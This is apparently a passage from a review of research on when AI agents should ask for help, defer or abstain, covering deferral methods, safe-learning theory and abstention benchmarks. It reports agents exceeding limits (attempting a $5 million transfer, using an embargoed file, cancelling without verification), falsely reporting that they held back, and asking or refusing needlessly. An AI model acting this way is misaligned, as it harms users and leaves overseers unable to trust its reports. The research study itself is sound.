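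In a simulated 15-step process, the automated policy made choices that did no immediate harm but often led to a bad state later. SLTD handed over control before the bad state occurred. A version based only on immediate reward did not hand over until the process had reached that state.

With SLTD, the average total reward was 8.0, compared with −1.8 for the automated policy alone and 5.5 for the expert alone. The expert made about half of the decisions. In a diabetes simulation, the corresponding rewards were 36.9, 13.2 and 34.2, and the expert made 40% of the decisions. The combination could do better than the expert because the expert was not best in every situation. However, another program acted as the doctor in the diabetes test, so the result does not show how a real doctor would respond to being called in partway through.

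### Calling a larger model for single steps

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies deferral to language-model agents. A cheap model proposes each action, and the system measures how uncertain the model was while writing it. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger, more expensive model chooses that action instead before the cheap model resumes. The researchers set the threshold using 100 practice runs, aiming for about five calls to the larger model per run.

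They tested it on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld and 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-80B as the cheap model and GPT-5.2 as the larger one.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 when uncertain | 80.8% | 95.0% |
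| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the agent made 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2 when uncertain, about 15% of the 9,898 calls GPT-5.2 needed alone. Computing for all the tasks cost about $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. The combined system had a slightly higher success rate, but the difference could be due to chance. In MiniGrid, the combined system made 18% as many calls as the larger model alone but did not match its performance.

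Most of the improvement came from using the larger model at all. Calling it at random steps, about as often, gave 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained in ALFWorld. Calling it when uncertain added the other 3.8 points, which is fairly small compared with the margin of error, although this method also did at least as well as random calls in the other combinations of models.

Piatrashyn and colleagues used uncertainty as a stand-in for intervention value. This is reasonable when the helper is usually better than the agent and rarely does harm, because intervention value then mostly rises with the agent's risk of a mistake. Uncertainty would be less suitable for a helper like the critic, which often spoiled good runs.

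### Where in a run help pays

In a longer task, a risk score can keep rising while the chance of recovery falls. ReDAct's calls for help in ALFWorld came mostly late in the runs. The cheap model became more uncertain as a failing attempt went on, so it called most often when the attempt was already going wrong. In the failed coding runs described earlier, recovery typically became impossible before the first visible sign of failure.

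Stepping in at the start can be worse than stepping in later. On HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues traced all the spoiled runs to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. They recommend waiting at least two steps. In one test, the success rate was 57% with no interventions, 53% when the critic could step in only after step 5, and 51% when it could step in at any time.

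Waiting to intervene had the opposite effect on household tasks. Undoing actions at any point raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 7.9%, but undoing them only late in the run lowered it to 4.3%. This is probably because the agent could often answer a HotpotQA question immediately, so interrupting it early could turn a success into a failure, whereas in the household tasks it rarely succeeded and had only 15 actions, so a late correction left it few actions in which to recover.

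The most direct evidence on timing comes from Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs by two agents on three sets of tasks and tried four kinds of intervention at every step except the last. These ranged from asking the agent to reflect on its progress to having a stronger model choose the next action. After each intervention, they let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

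On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated phone and web apps, uncertainty was moderately good at identifying failing runs but much worse at showing when to help. Within a failing run, even the most useful measure of uncertainty was only weakly related to how much help achieved at each step, with a typical rank correlation of 0.15. Helping at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 14 points for one agent and 32 for the other.

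In runs that help could save, help did the most good in the middle, but the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third. Helping at a step marked wrong even gained less than helping at one marked right. By the time an action is clearly wrong, the agent may have been following a poor plan for many steps.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured results of help and limited the share of successful runs it could disturb. Agents with the monitor outperformed unaided agents in all 12 combinations of task set, agent, and timing of help (during or after the run), by 7.8 points on average. Removing the limit reduced the gain in nine of the 12.

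They also tested ReDAct's rule for when to ask, limited to one intervention per run. On AppWorld, it raised one agent's success rate from 69.0% to 69.4% and lowered the other's from 65.5% to 64.3%. The monitor trained on results reached 73.6% and 66.6%. This suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor guide when there is only one chance to help, though it doesn't test the full ReDAct system, which normally asks several times per run.

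## When help teaches the agent: why requests can become rarer

So far, each answer has helped with one step or a few steps that depend on the same fact. An agent that remembers answers can also reuse them in similar situations, so an early question is worth more than a late one.

Suppose an agent is clearing old files for a company and is 95% sure that it can delete a certain kind of log. If it is wrong, each deletion costs $40, and nobody will notice until the work is over. Asking the administrator costs $10. For a single file the expected loss is $2, so the agent should go ahead. For 20 such files the expected loss is $40, so it should ask. If asking costs c and each wrong deletion costs D, the confidence the agent needs to act without asking rises from 1 − c/D for one file to 1 − c/(ND) for N files, which here means from 0.75 to 0.9875. But one answer covers all 20 files, so a longer run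 can require more confidence before acting and still need fewer questions per step.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what such an agent can guarantee when some mistakes are final.

### Why a low average is not enough

In the model, the agent faces a sequence of n situations. In each one it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as deleting the only copy of a company's accounts. The payoff is 1 minus the hazard, and the product of all the payoffs is the chance of completing the whole run without a catastrophe.

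The agent never sees the payoffs, because people usually learn whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe in 99% of runs and the agent in 96%, the regret is 3 percentage points.

In most theories of learning by trial and error, the goal is a low average regret per step. An agent can meet that goal even if its total number of mistakes keeps growing, as long as mistakes become rarer. Suppose an agent makes √n mistakes in n steps, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

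| Steps | Mistakes | Mistakes per step | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |

This agent learns well by the usual standard, yet it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the longest run. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as runs get longer. Risk only adds up during a run, so the agent meets this requirement by setting its level of caution according to the planned length, taking more care from the first step if the run will be long.

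### When rare questions cannot work

In general, no agent can meet this goal while asking more and more rarely. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps at which an agent asks approaches zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof uses situations that differ only in a number between 0 and 1. Suppose this range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. In a run of a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes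 and has roughly a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

In this example, similar situations carry similar risks, and each mistake is tiny. The agent still fails because the mentor's choices have no overall pattern that it could learn from a few answers.

### Acting on precedent

With two further assumptions, both the total regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero as runs get longer.

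One assumption is local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. For any earlier situation x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ G‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and G is a fixed number. If G is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the old answer adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

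The other assumption is that the mentor's policy, its rule for choosing actions, belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of choices. If an administrator deletes all files above some age, the class of possible age rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. A finite VC dimension is enough if situations arise with some randomness and do not concentrate too heavily in one small region.

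If an opponent can choose the situations freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the opponent can force. Even the simple age rule fails this stricter test, because the opponent can keep choosing ages closer to the cutoff.

The algorithm adds a familiarity test to an ordinary learner. The learner proposes an action by weighting candidate policies by how well they match the mentor's past answers. The agent then looks for a past situation, within a distance ε of the current one, in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it acts, and otherwise it asks. It also occasionally asks at random, because it would otherwise never discover the learner's mistakes in familiar situations.

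For example, if the agent proposes deleting an invoice, only files that the administrator chose to delete count as precedents. A nearly identical invoice that the administrator kept does not permit the agent to delete this one.

The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each. If the learner makes M mistakes on average, those mistakes add at most GεM to the chance of catastrophe. If G is 0.1, ε is 0.001 and M is 50, they add at most 0.5 percentage points.

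The number of questions is limited too. When the mentor confirms a proposal in an unfamiliar situation, the agent gains a precedent at least ε away from all the others for that action, and a limited space has room for only so many precedents that far apart. When the mentor disagrees, the agent has found one of the learner's mistakes, which are also limited in number.

Plaut and colleagues choose a smaller ε for longer runs. The agent then needs a closer precedent before it acts alone, but it also collects more precedents, so it asks for help on a smaller share of steps.

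### Heaven or Hell

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not achieve anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards when some actions are irreversible.

They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". At the first step, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, and the agent can't undo its choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had described the same kind of trap with two environments that differ only in which action is bad. No algorithm can do well in both without help.

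Suppose Heaven pays $1 per step and Hell pays nothing. Guessing earns an average of $5 over ten steps and $500 over 1,000. Asking a $1 question first earns $9 over ten steps and $999 over 1,000, so the net gain from asking grows from $4 to $499.

Some common measures of regret don't count this loss. Some compare an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in Hell gets a perfect score because every action there is equally bad. Others assume the agent starts afresh after each attempt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compare this to a driving agent that gets a new car every time it crashes. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to do well by such measures in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they meet.

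Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They show that the algorithm already described keeps average regret per step close to zero in long runs, although total regret can still grow.

A wrong turn can lose at most the rewards of all the remaining steps. Suppose the total chance of a wrong turn is 5% in a 100-step run and 2% in a 1,000-step run, and each step is worth up to $1. The maximum expected loss rises from about $5 to $20, but the maximum per step falls from 5 cents to 2. Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound rests on similar reasoning, except that here asking for help makes the total chance of a wrong turn shrink as runs get longer.

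### What the mentor has to be like

An agent with low regret is only about as safe as its mentor, and even a careful mentor's small risks add up over a long run.

The mentor's policy also has to stay the same. Suppose the company decides to keep all logs for ten years. The agent has many precedents for deleting younger logs, so it will keep deleting them until a random question reveals the change. If it asks at random in 1% of steps, this takes at least 100 steps on average, and one contrary answer may not be enough to change the agent's proposals. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if an agent never asks and ignores feedback after acting, its behaviour cannot depend on when the person's preferences changed. Where rules or preferences can change, the rate of asking should therefore stay above zero.

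People also give different answers to the same question. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues allow for this in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), and the number of questions their method needs depends partly on how often the expert is nearly undecided. They also show that the number of examples needed to learn from recorded demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues found that recordings are enough, but only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

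Careless answers do more harm when the agent reuses them. If the administrator approves a deletion without looking, the approval becomes a precedent for every similar file. The theory measures the demand on the mentor's attention only by the number of questions, and it assumes that answers stay accurate however many arrive. But a new agent has no precedents, so many of its questions come at the start, when they are most likely to overwhelm the mentor and a wrong answer can affect the most later decisions.

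### Judging what is familiar

The agent also needs a reliable measure of similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. If the risk jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would lead the agent to rely on the wrong precedent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an unsolved problem.

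Instead of measuring distances, an agent can compare several models of what the mentor would do. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts a 90% chance that the mentor would delete a file and a 10% chance that the mentor would keep it, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The agent deletes the file with probability 60%, keeps it with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. As the mentor's answers accumulate, the leading models come to agree and the agent asks less often.

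In a small simulation, this agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. Only about three in eight steps needed a recommendation, so it asked at roughly 4% of those. But one of its roughly half a million models matched the human adviser exactly, which would rarely happen outside a simulation.

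Another approach makes the agent pessimistic about anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its leading models of the world and defers to a mentor less and less often. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the idea. Its agent learns to expect good rewards but always considers a huge loss possible. In a new situation it cannot rule that loss out, so its expected reward drops and it hands control to a mentor.

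The expected number of these safety handovers stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn better strategies, and the number of these steps grows only slightly faster than n^(2/3). However, no computer can run this agent exactly. Its caution also blocks new things that are harmless, so it may be unable to outdo its mentors at anything that requires a new approach.

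### How slowly the questions become rarer

In the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2k+2)), where k is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Describing a file by its age takes one dimension, and describing it by age and size takes two. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the guarantee changes with length but can't be used to predict how often a particular agent would ask.

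| Dimensions (k) | Share of steps, 10,000-step run | Share of steps, 1,000,000-step run | Increase in length that halves the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | about 4 million times |

The guarantee on regret improves slowly as well. It includes a logarithmic factor that, with ten dimensions, can make the bound rise for more than a billion steps before falling. An office agent that reads emails and documents would probably need far more than ten dimensions to describe its situation. The result proves that an agent can become self-sufficient, but it is of little use for estimating how soon a practical one would.

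The rates are slow partly because the agent starts with no information and has to cover the whole range of situations with its own questions. Records of earlier work could help. In *Ask to Learn*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) study a program that has such records and can request more examples. The program chooses a situation, a collaborator with fixed habits chooses the action, and a simulator returns the result. By concentrating on the comparisons that the records left unsettled, the program identified a nearly optimal policy with 3 to 22 times fewer requests than simpler methods needed.

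But more requests cannot provide new examples of an action that the collaborator never takes. If the administrator never deletes contracts, the agent cannot learn from the administrator's examples what would happen if it deleted one.

### One long task or many similar ones

In this theory, the same guarantee covers a run of 100,000 steps whether it is one task or 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each, provided that the agent keeps its precedents between tasks and that neither the mentor's policy nor the range of situations changes. With one dimension, and again leaving out constant factors, the formula gives about 5,600 questions for the whole run. An agent that forgot everything between tasks would ask about 32 questions in each, or nearly 32,000 in all.

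Treating the tasks as one run also makes the safety guarantee stricter, because the total regret then measures the added chance of a catastrophe in any of the 1,000 tasks. The agent therefore needs closer precedents than it would for one task.

A single long task may offer far fewer chances to reuse answers than a series of similar tasks. An agent that books hundreds of hotel stays will soon have precedents for most of its choices, but one that plans a single expedition may move from flights to visas, medical insurance and a chartered boat, and have as much reason to ask at the last step as at the first. The limit on the number of questions depends partly on the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power k, the number of dimensions. With two dimensions, doubling that distance quadruples this part of the limit.

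## How well tested agents decide when to stop or ask

Under the rules derived so far, an agent should hold back when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the loss from asking, and otherwise go ahead. Most tests of real agents only check whether the agent stops when a task has an obvious problem and finishes it when nothing is wrong, and agents often fail even these simpler tests.

### Two versions of the same task

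Liu and colleagues built the AGENTABSTAIN benchmark from 263 pairs of tasks. In the first version of each task, the agent has what it needs and should proceed. In the second, a single change to the request, the tools or the data means it should not. In one pair, a disaster-relief agent must check that supplies are available before requesting them, but the second version lacks the tool for checking.

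An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first version and refuses or asks in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't average more than 25%.

Across 17 models, the average score was 45.7%. The table shows the two best models, the worst and two others.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
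|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

The margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so the top two are tied. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have abstained. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that did better at abstaining than at acting.

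Models that got better at completing tasks did not always get better at abstaining. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of the tasks it should have completed, compared with 75% for GPT-5, but it abstained correctly less often (61% against 70%). Newer Claude and Gemini models did get better at abstaining.

Models got 67% of pairs right when the problem was a missing tool, but only 28% when two sources of evidence contradicted each other.

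### Little extra caution when actions change something

In about half the pairs, the agent had to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the rest, it only had to report what it found. Mistakes usually do more harm in the first group, so an agent that took this into account would require more confidence there and abstain more often.

The models were no more likely to abstain correctly when a task would change state. They did so on 58.5% of the state-changing tasks that called for abstaining and 61.8% of the read-only ones. The scoring was stricter for state-changing tasks, because the agent had to both withhold the action and say so. But an AI judge that read only the final replies found similar refusal rates in both groups, 63% and 62%.

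This is indirect evidence about how agents weigh stakes, because some state changes are easy to undo and the agents had no figures for the harm a mistake would cause. Individual cases are more worrying. When asked to transfer $5 million from a personal bank account, three models tried to do it, and the payments failed only because the account held $4,825.33.

### Going ahead after the problem appears

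In 97 of the pairs, the agent can discover the problem only while working. Liu and colleagues identified when the problem first became visible in each run. In 74% of the failures, the problem had appeared in a tool's output and the agent went ahead anyway. In another 23%, the agent never came across the problem, and in 3%, the agent acted before it could have seen the problem.

An agent can fail to recognise a problem that appears in a tool's output, so the evidence doesn't fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the agents mostly fail to act on problems they are aware of. In one task, location records put a person in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, too fast for someone on foot. None of the models tested on this task worked that out, although they all had the records.

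In other cases the agent clearly noticed the problem. GPT-5.4 noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then used it to write the requested analysis. Another task allowed the agent to cancel a booking only after verifying the traveller, but the verification tool was broken. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 got an error on all five tries and cancelled anyway.

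In the most misleading failures, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention, the agent acts and then claims to have held back. The researchers found 115 cases, or 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have abstained. The rate was about 10% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on state-changing tasks. Such a false report makes recovery less likely, because a person who thinks a payment has not gone out has no reason to ask the bank to return it.

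In another 17.8% of runs, the agent avoided the harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts these runs as failures. Counting them as successes would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to about 75%.

### Stopping too late

An agent that eventually stops may still have wasted many steps. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang measured this delay using 13 agent systems and more than 28,000 tasks. The agents had to shop on a simulated website, work at a command line or answer questions, and some of the tasks were impossible or unclear.

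On the shopping tasks, the strongest agent eventually stopped in 83.2% of the cases where it should have, but stopped promptly in only 26.7%. At the command line, no tested version of GPT-5.4-mini stopped promptly more than 21.6% of the time. Larger models improved more at stopping eventually than at stopping promptly.

In AGENTABSTAIN, by contrast, agents that correctly stopped after finding a problem made an average of only 0.5 to 2.7 more tool calls before stopping, depending on the model. These averages exclude agents that never stopped. The type of evidence may also explain part of the difference. An agent can tell from a single "do not delete" label that it should stop, but it may need several failed searches to conclude that a shop doesn't sell an item.

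Luo and colleagues reduced the delay by adding written advice, drawn from 20 earlier runs, to the agent's instructions. On the shopping tasks, the rate of stopping promptly rose from 26.7% to 57.4%, and the rate of stopping eventually rose to 100%. Any such advice risks causing unnecessary stops, which already became more common in the shopping and command-line tasks as the agents took more turns.

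### Telling an agent that it may quit

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent that it can quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or controlling a smart lock. The requests were harmless but left out important details. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

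Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. A stronger instruction required the agent to quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.39 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows the effect of the stronger instruction on four of the models.

| Model | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
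|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.21 | −0.01 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.04 | +0.03 | 1% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 points on average, while the six open ones gained 0.04. Most models also scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness without the instruction, so their scores had little room to fall. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

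The researchers chose tasks with hidden risks and used a simulator designed to bring those risks out. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a safe task.

AGENTABSTAIN can be used to answer that question because it pairs each risky task with a matching safe one. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check for problems and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

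| Model | Both right, before | Both right, after | Right when it should act, before | Right when it should act, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 62.9% | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 58.2% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 51.2% | 76.1% | 56.4% |

The instruction greatly helped the two models that had been too ready to act, but it made Claude Opus 4.7 worse overall because it was already cautious. The gains may be smaller in practice, since the researchers knew which problems the benchmark contained when they wrote the instruction. A milder instruction, which only permitted the agent to ask or decline, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 55.6%.

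A method called signal detection separates an agent's willingness to abstain from its ability to tell when it should. Let H be the share of should-abstain tasks on which the agent abstains, and F the share of should-act tasks on which it does. Its ability to distinguish the two is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For Claude Opus 4.7, d′ hardly changed, from 1.73 to 1.77, so the strict instruction made it abstain more without making it much better at judging when to. For Gemini 3 Flash, d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so its judgment improved as well.

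### A checkpoint outside the model

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a software checkpoint that pauses an agent's next action if the agent lacks information the action requires, can't confirm something the action depends on, or lacks approval for a serious commitment. For example, a request to "give Sarah a bonus" doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why. The checkpoint would name the missing details so that the agent could ask for them and then continue the task.

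These triggers come from each action's requirements, so the checkpoint does not depend on the agent's confidence. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the checkpoint blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and let 75–92% of authorised cases proceed.

Both kinds of error add up over a long task. If the best of these rates applied independently to each action, a task with ten authorised actions would have only a 43% chance of avoiding an unnecessary stop. A task with ten hazardous actions would have a 61% chance of letting at least one through. Unnecessary stops may be acceptable when each leads to a question that costs $10, but a 9% chance of missing a hazardous payment could still be too high.

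### Newer models that ask too much

Tests on newer models have found the opposite problem as well. In *ASK, RELAX, OR ACT?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which missing information they need. Suppose a group is choosing a flat and one person's preference is unknown. If the same flat is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it without asking. If the best flat depends on the answer, it should ask. If no flat meets the group's requirements, it should suggest relaxing one.

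The benchmark's 4,320 tasks come in groups of six, each made up of three pairs. In each pair, one task calls for a decision and the other for a question or a relaxed requirement. GPT-6 Astra made the right choice on 92.6% of single tasks and on both tasks in 85.6% of pairs. It got all six right in 65% of groups, close to the 63% expected if its errors were independent across tasks.

Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. It was wrong on 14% of those tasks but on less than 1% of the tasks that called for a question or a relaxed requirement. Claude 5 Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on tasks where it should have acted.

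Gemini 3.1 Pro took both tests. It leaned towards acting on AGENTABSTAIN but intervened unnecessarily on many of the new tasks, so the difference in results isn't simply that newer models are more cautious. The format may be responsible, because two of the four possible answers in the new test are to ask a question, whereas an agent using tools has to notice for itself that something is wrong.

Some of the unnecessary questions also came from how the researchers had asked for the answer. In a separate comparison using 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.3% when the instructions specified exactly what each answer should contain. Every answer under the original instructions had been readable.

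Zavattari and colleagues studied why small open models ask unnecessary questions. In most of the models, internal activity marked a request as clear, but the model asked about it anyway. Altering that activity as the models decided whether to ask turned 72–100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions. When the researchers intervened only if a model was about to ask about a request it had internally marked as clear, they removed most of the burden on a simulated supervisor and kept the necessary questions. The models' high rates of over-asking may not be typical, since only five of the 13 model families considered met the study's conditions.

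Some repeated questions arose simply because the model wasn't shown its own previous question. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, three models asked again in 45–67% of cases about something the user had already answered, but stopped once the software showed each model its previous question.

### Asking the questions that change the decision

An agent can ask many questions and still miss the information it needs. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. A simulated operator, modelled on recorded sessions with people, has facts missing from the agent's records. In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The two deadlines sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan.

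The value of learning a fact is the loss that even the safest plan might suffer without it. If ℓ₀(x) is the loss from plan x when the fact is false and ℓ₁(x) the loss when it is true, this value is

Δ = minₓ max{ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x)}.

A loss of 0 means the plan is the best possible, and every plan that would not work gets the maximum loss of 1. If the same plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking.

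The value of one answer can depend on what else the agent knows. The return time of vehicle 1 has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other missing facts. For the limit of 25 minutes per ride, Δ rises from 0 to 0.141.

GPT-6.1 Sol was the strongest of the four models tested. The table shows its average loss at each level of difficulty. The model could ask questions before making its first plan and revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejected it.

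| Tasks | Questions asked | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan | Loss if told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (8) | 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Medium (8) | 8.3 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Hard (8) | 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Large (17) | 11.2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Largest (2) | 15.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The model could solve nearly all of these problems when it had the facts, so most of the loss came from failing to get them. Across all 43 tasks, 58% of its first plans would have failed.

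The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. On the 17 large tasks, this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions on these than on the easier tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

The test made asking harder than it would often be in practice, because the operator answered only questions about specific things. "Are there any other constraints?" revealed nothing, although a helpful dispatcher might well answer it. But this rule applied equally to facts that mattered and facts that didn't, so it doesn't explain why the models learned both kinds at similar rates.

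Limiting the number of questions is another way to test how well agents choose them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) limited eight models to between one and three questions on customer-service tasks. The burden on users' attention, which included added penalties for confusing or unnecessary questions, fell by 36–73%, while the models kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. For the same burden on attention, the best models gained more than twice as much from their questions as the others.

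Whether such a limit is worthwhile depends on the value of the task. If it loses 10% of the reward but halves the attention required, it is worthwhile only when the attention required without the limit is worth more than a fifth of the reward. This is unlikely for a major payment but quite possible for a routine enquiry.

### Training agents to abstain

Training can reward a model for abstaining when it would probably be wrong. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer each training question eight times. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0. Under this scoring, the model scores best on average by abstaining when its chance of being right is below one half.

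The method adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for abstaining, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were right. If a model gives one right answer, five wrong ones and two "I don't know" replies, p̂ is 1/6 and abstaining gets a bonus of 0.67. If five attempts are right and one is wrong, abstaining gets a penalty of 0.67. The signal for abstaining gets stronger as the question gets harder, but the break-even point stays where half the attempted answers are right.

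The method did better than fixed rewards on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, and the researchers trained each model just once. Pan and colleagues call each sampled answer a "trajectory", which usually means an agent's whole sequence of actions and their results. Their trajectories contain no actions, so the reward doesn't depend on later steps or on whether a mistake can be undone.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward. The model should stop when the expected reward from continuing is lower. In an agent's task, though, the value of stopping can change, for example once a booking agent has cancelled a flight.

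Training can also teach a model what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They trained a model to ask only when a request was ambiguous, and rewarded each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer. On three sets of questions, their small model outperformed the best rival method they tested. This reward would also suit agents if it measured the success of the finished task.

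The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt*, described earlier, came closer to this because Liu and colleagues trained it on the results of finished tasks. It beat two decision rules adapted from other work by about 0.15 on the environment's own scale. But the evidence for each choice is noisy, because the researchers tried each one only once from each point.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests varies task length, reversibility and the penalty for asking separately. AGENTABSTAIN compares tasks that change something with tasks that don't, but it doesn't penalize questions or include long tasks in which risk builds up gradually. Tang and colleagues use planning problems of different sizes, but a larger schedule is not a longer chain of dependent actions. Zhang varies how many questions an agent may ask but not the harm from a mistake.

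A more direct test would give agents the same decision with 10 or 100 steps left, with and without a way to undo the action, and with a small or large penalty for asking. It would also need to vary how the task is rewarded, because in the earlier calculations the better choice can reverse depending on whether the agent gets a single reward at the end or one at each step.

Such a test should also record the agent's confidence before each decision and compare it with how often the agent is right. An agent that acts too readily might be overestimating its chances of success or setting its threshold for acting too low, and a score based only on its choices doesn't show which.
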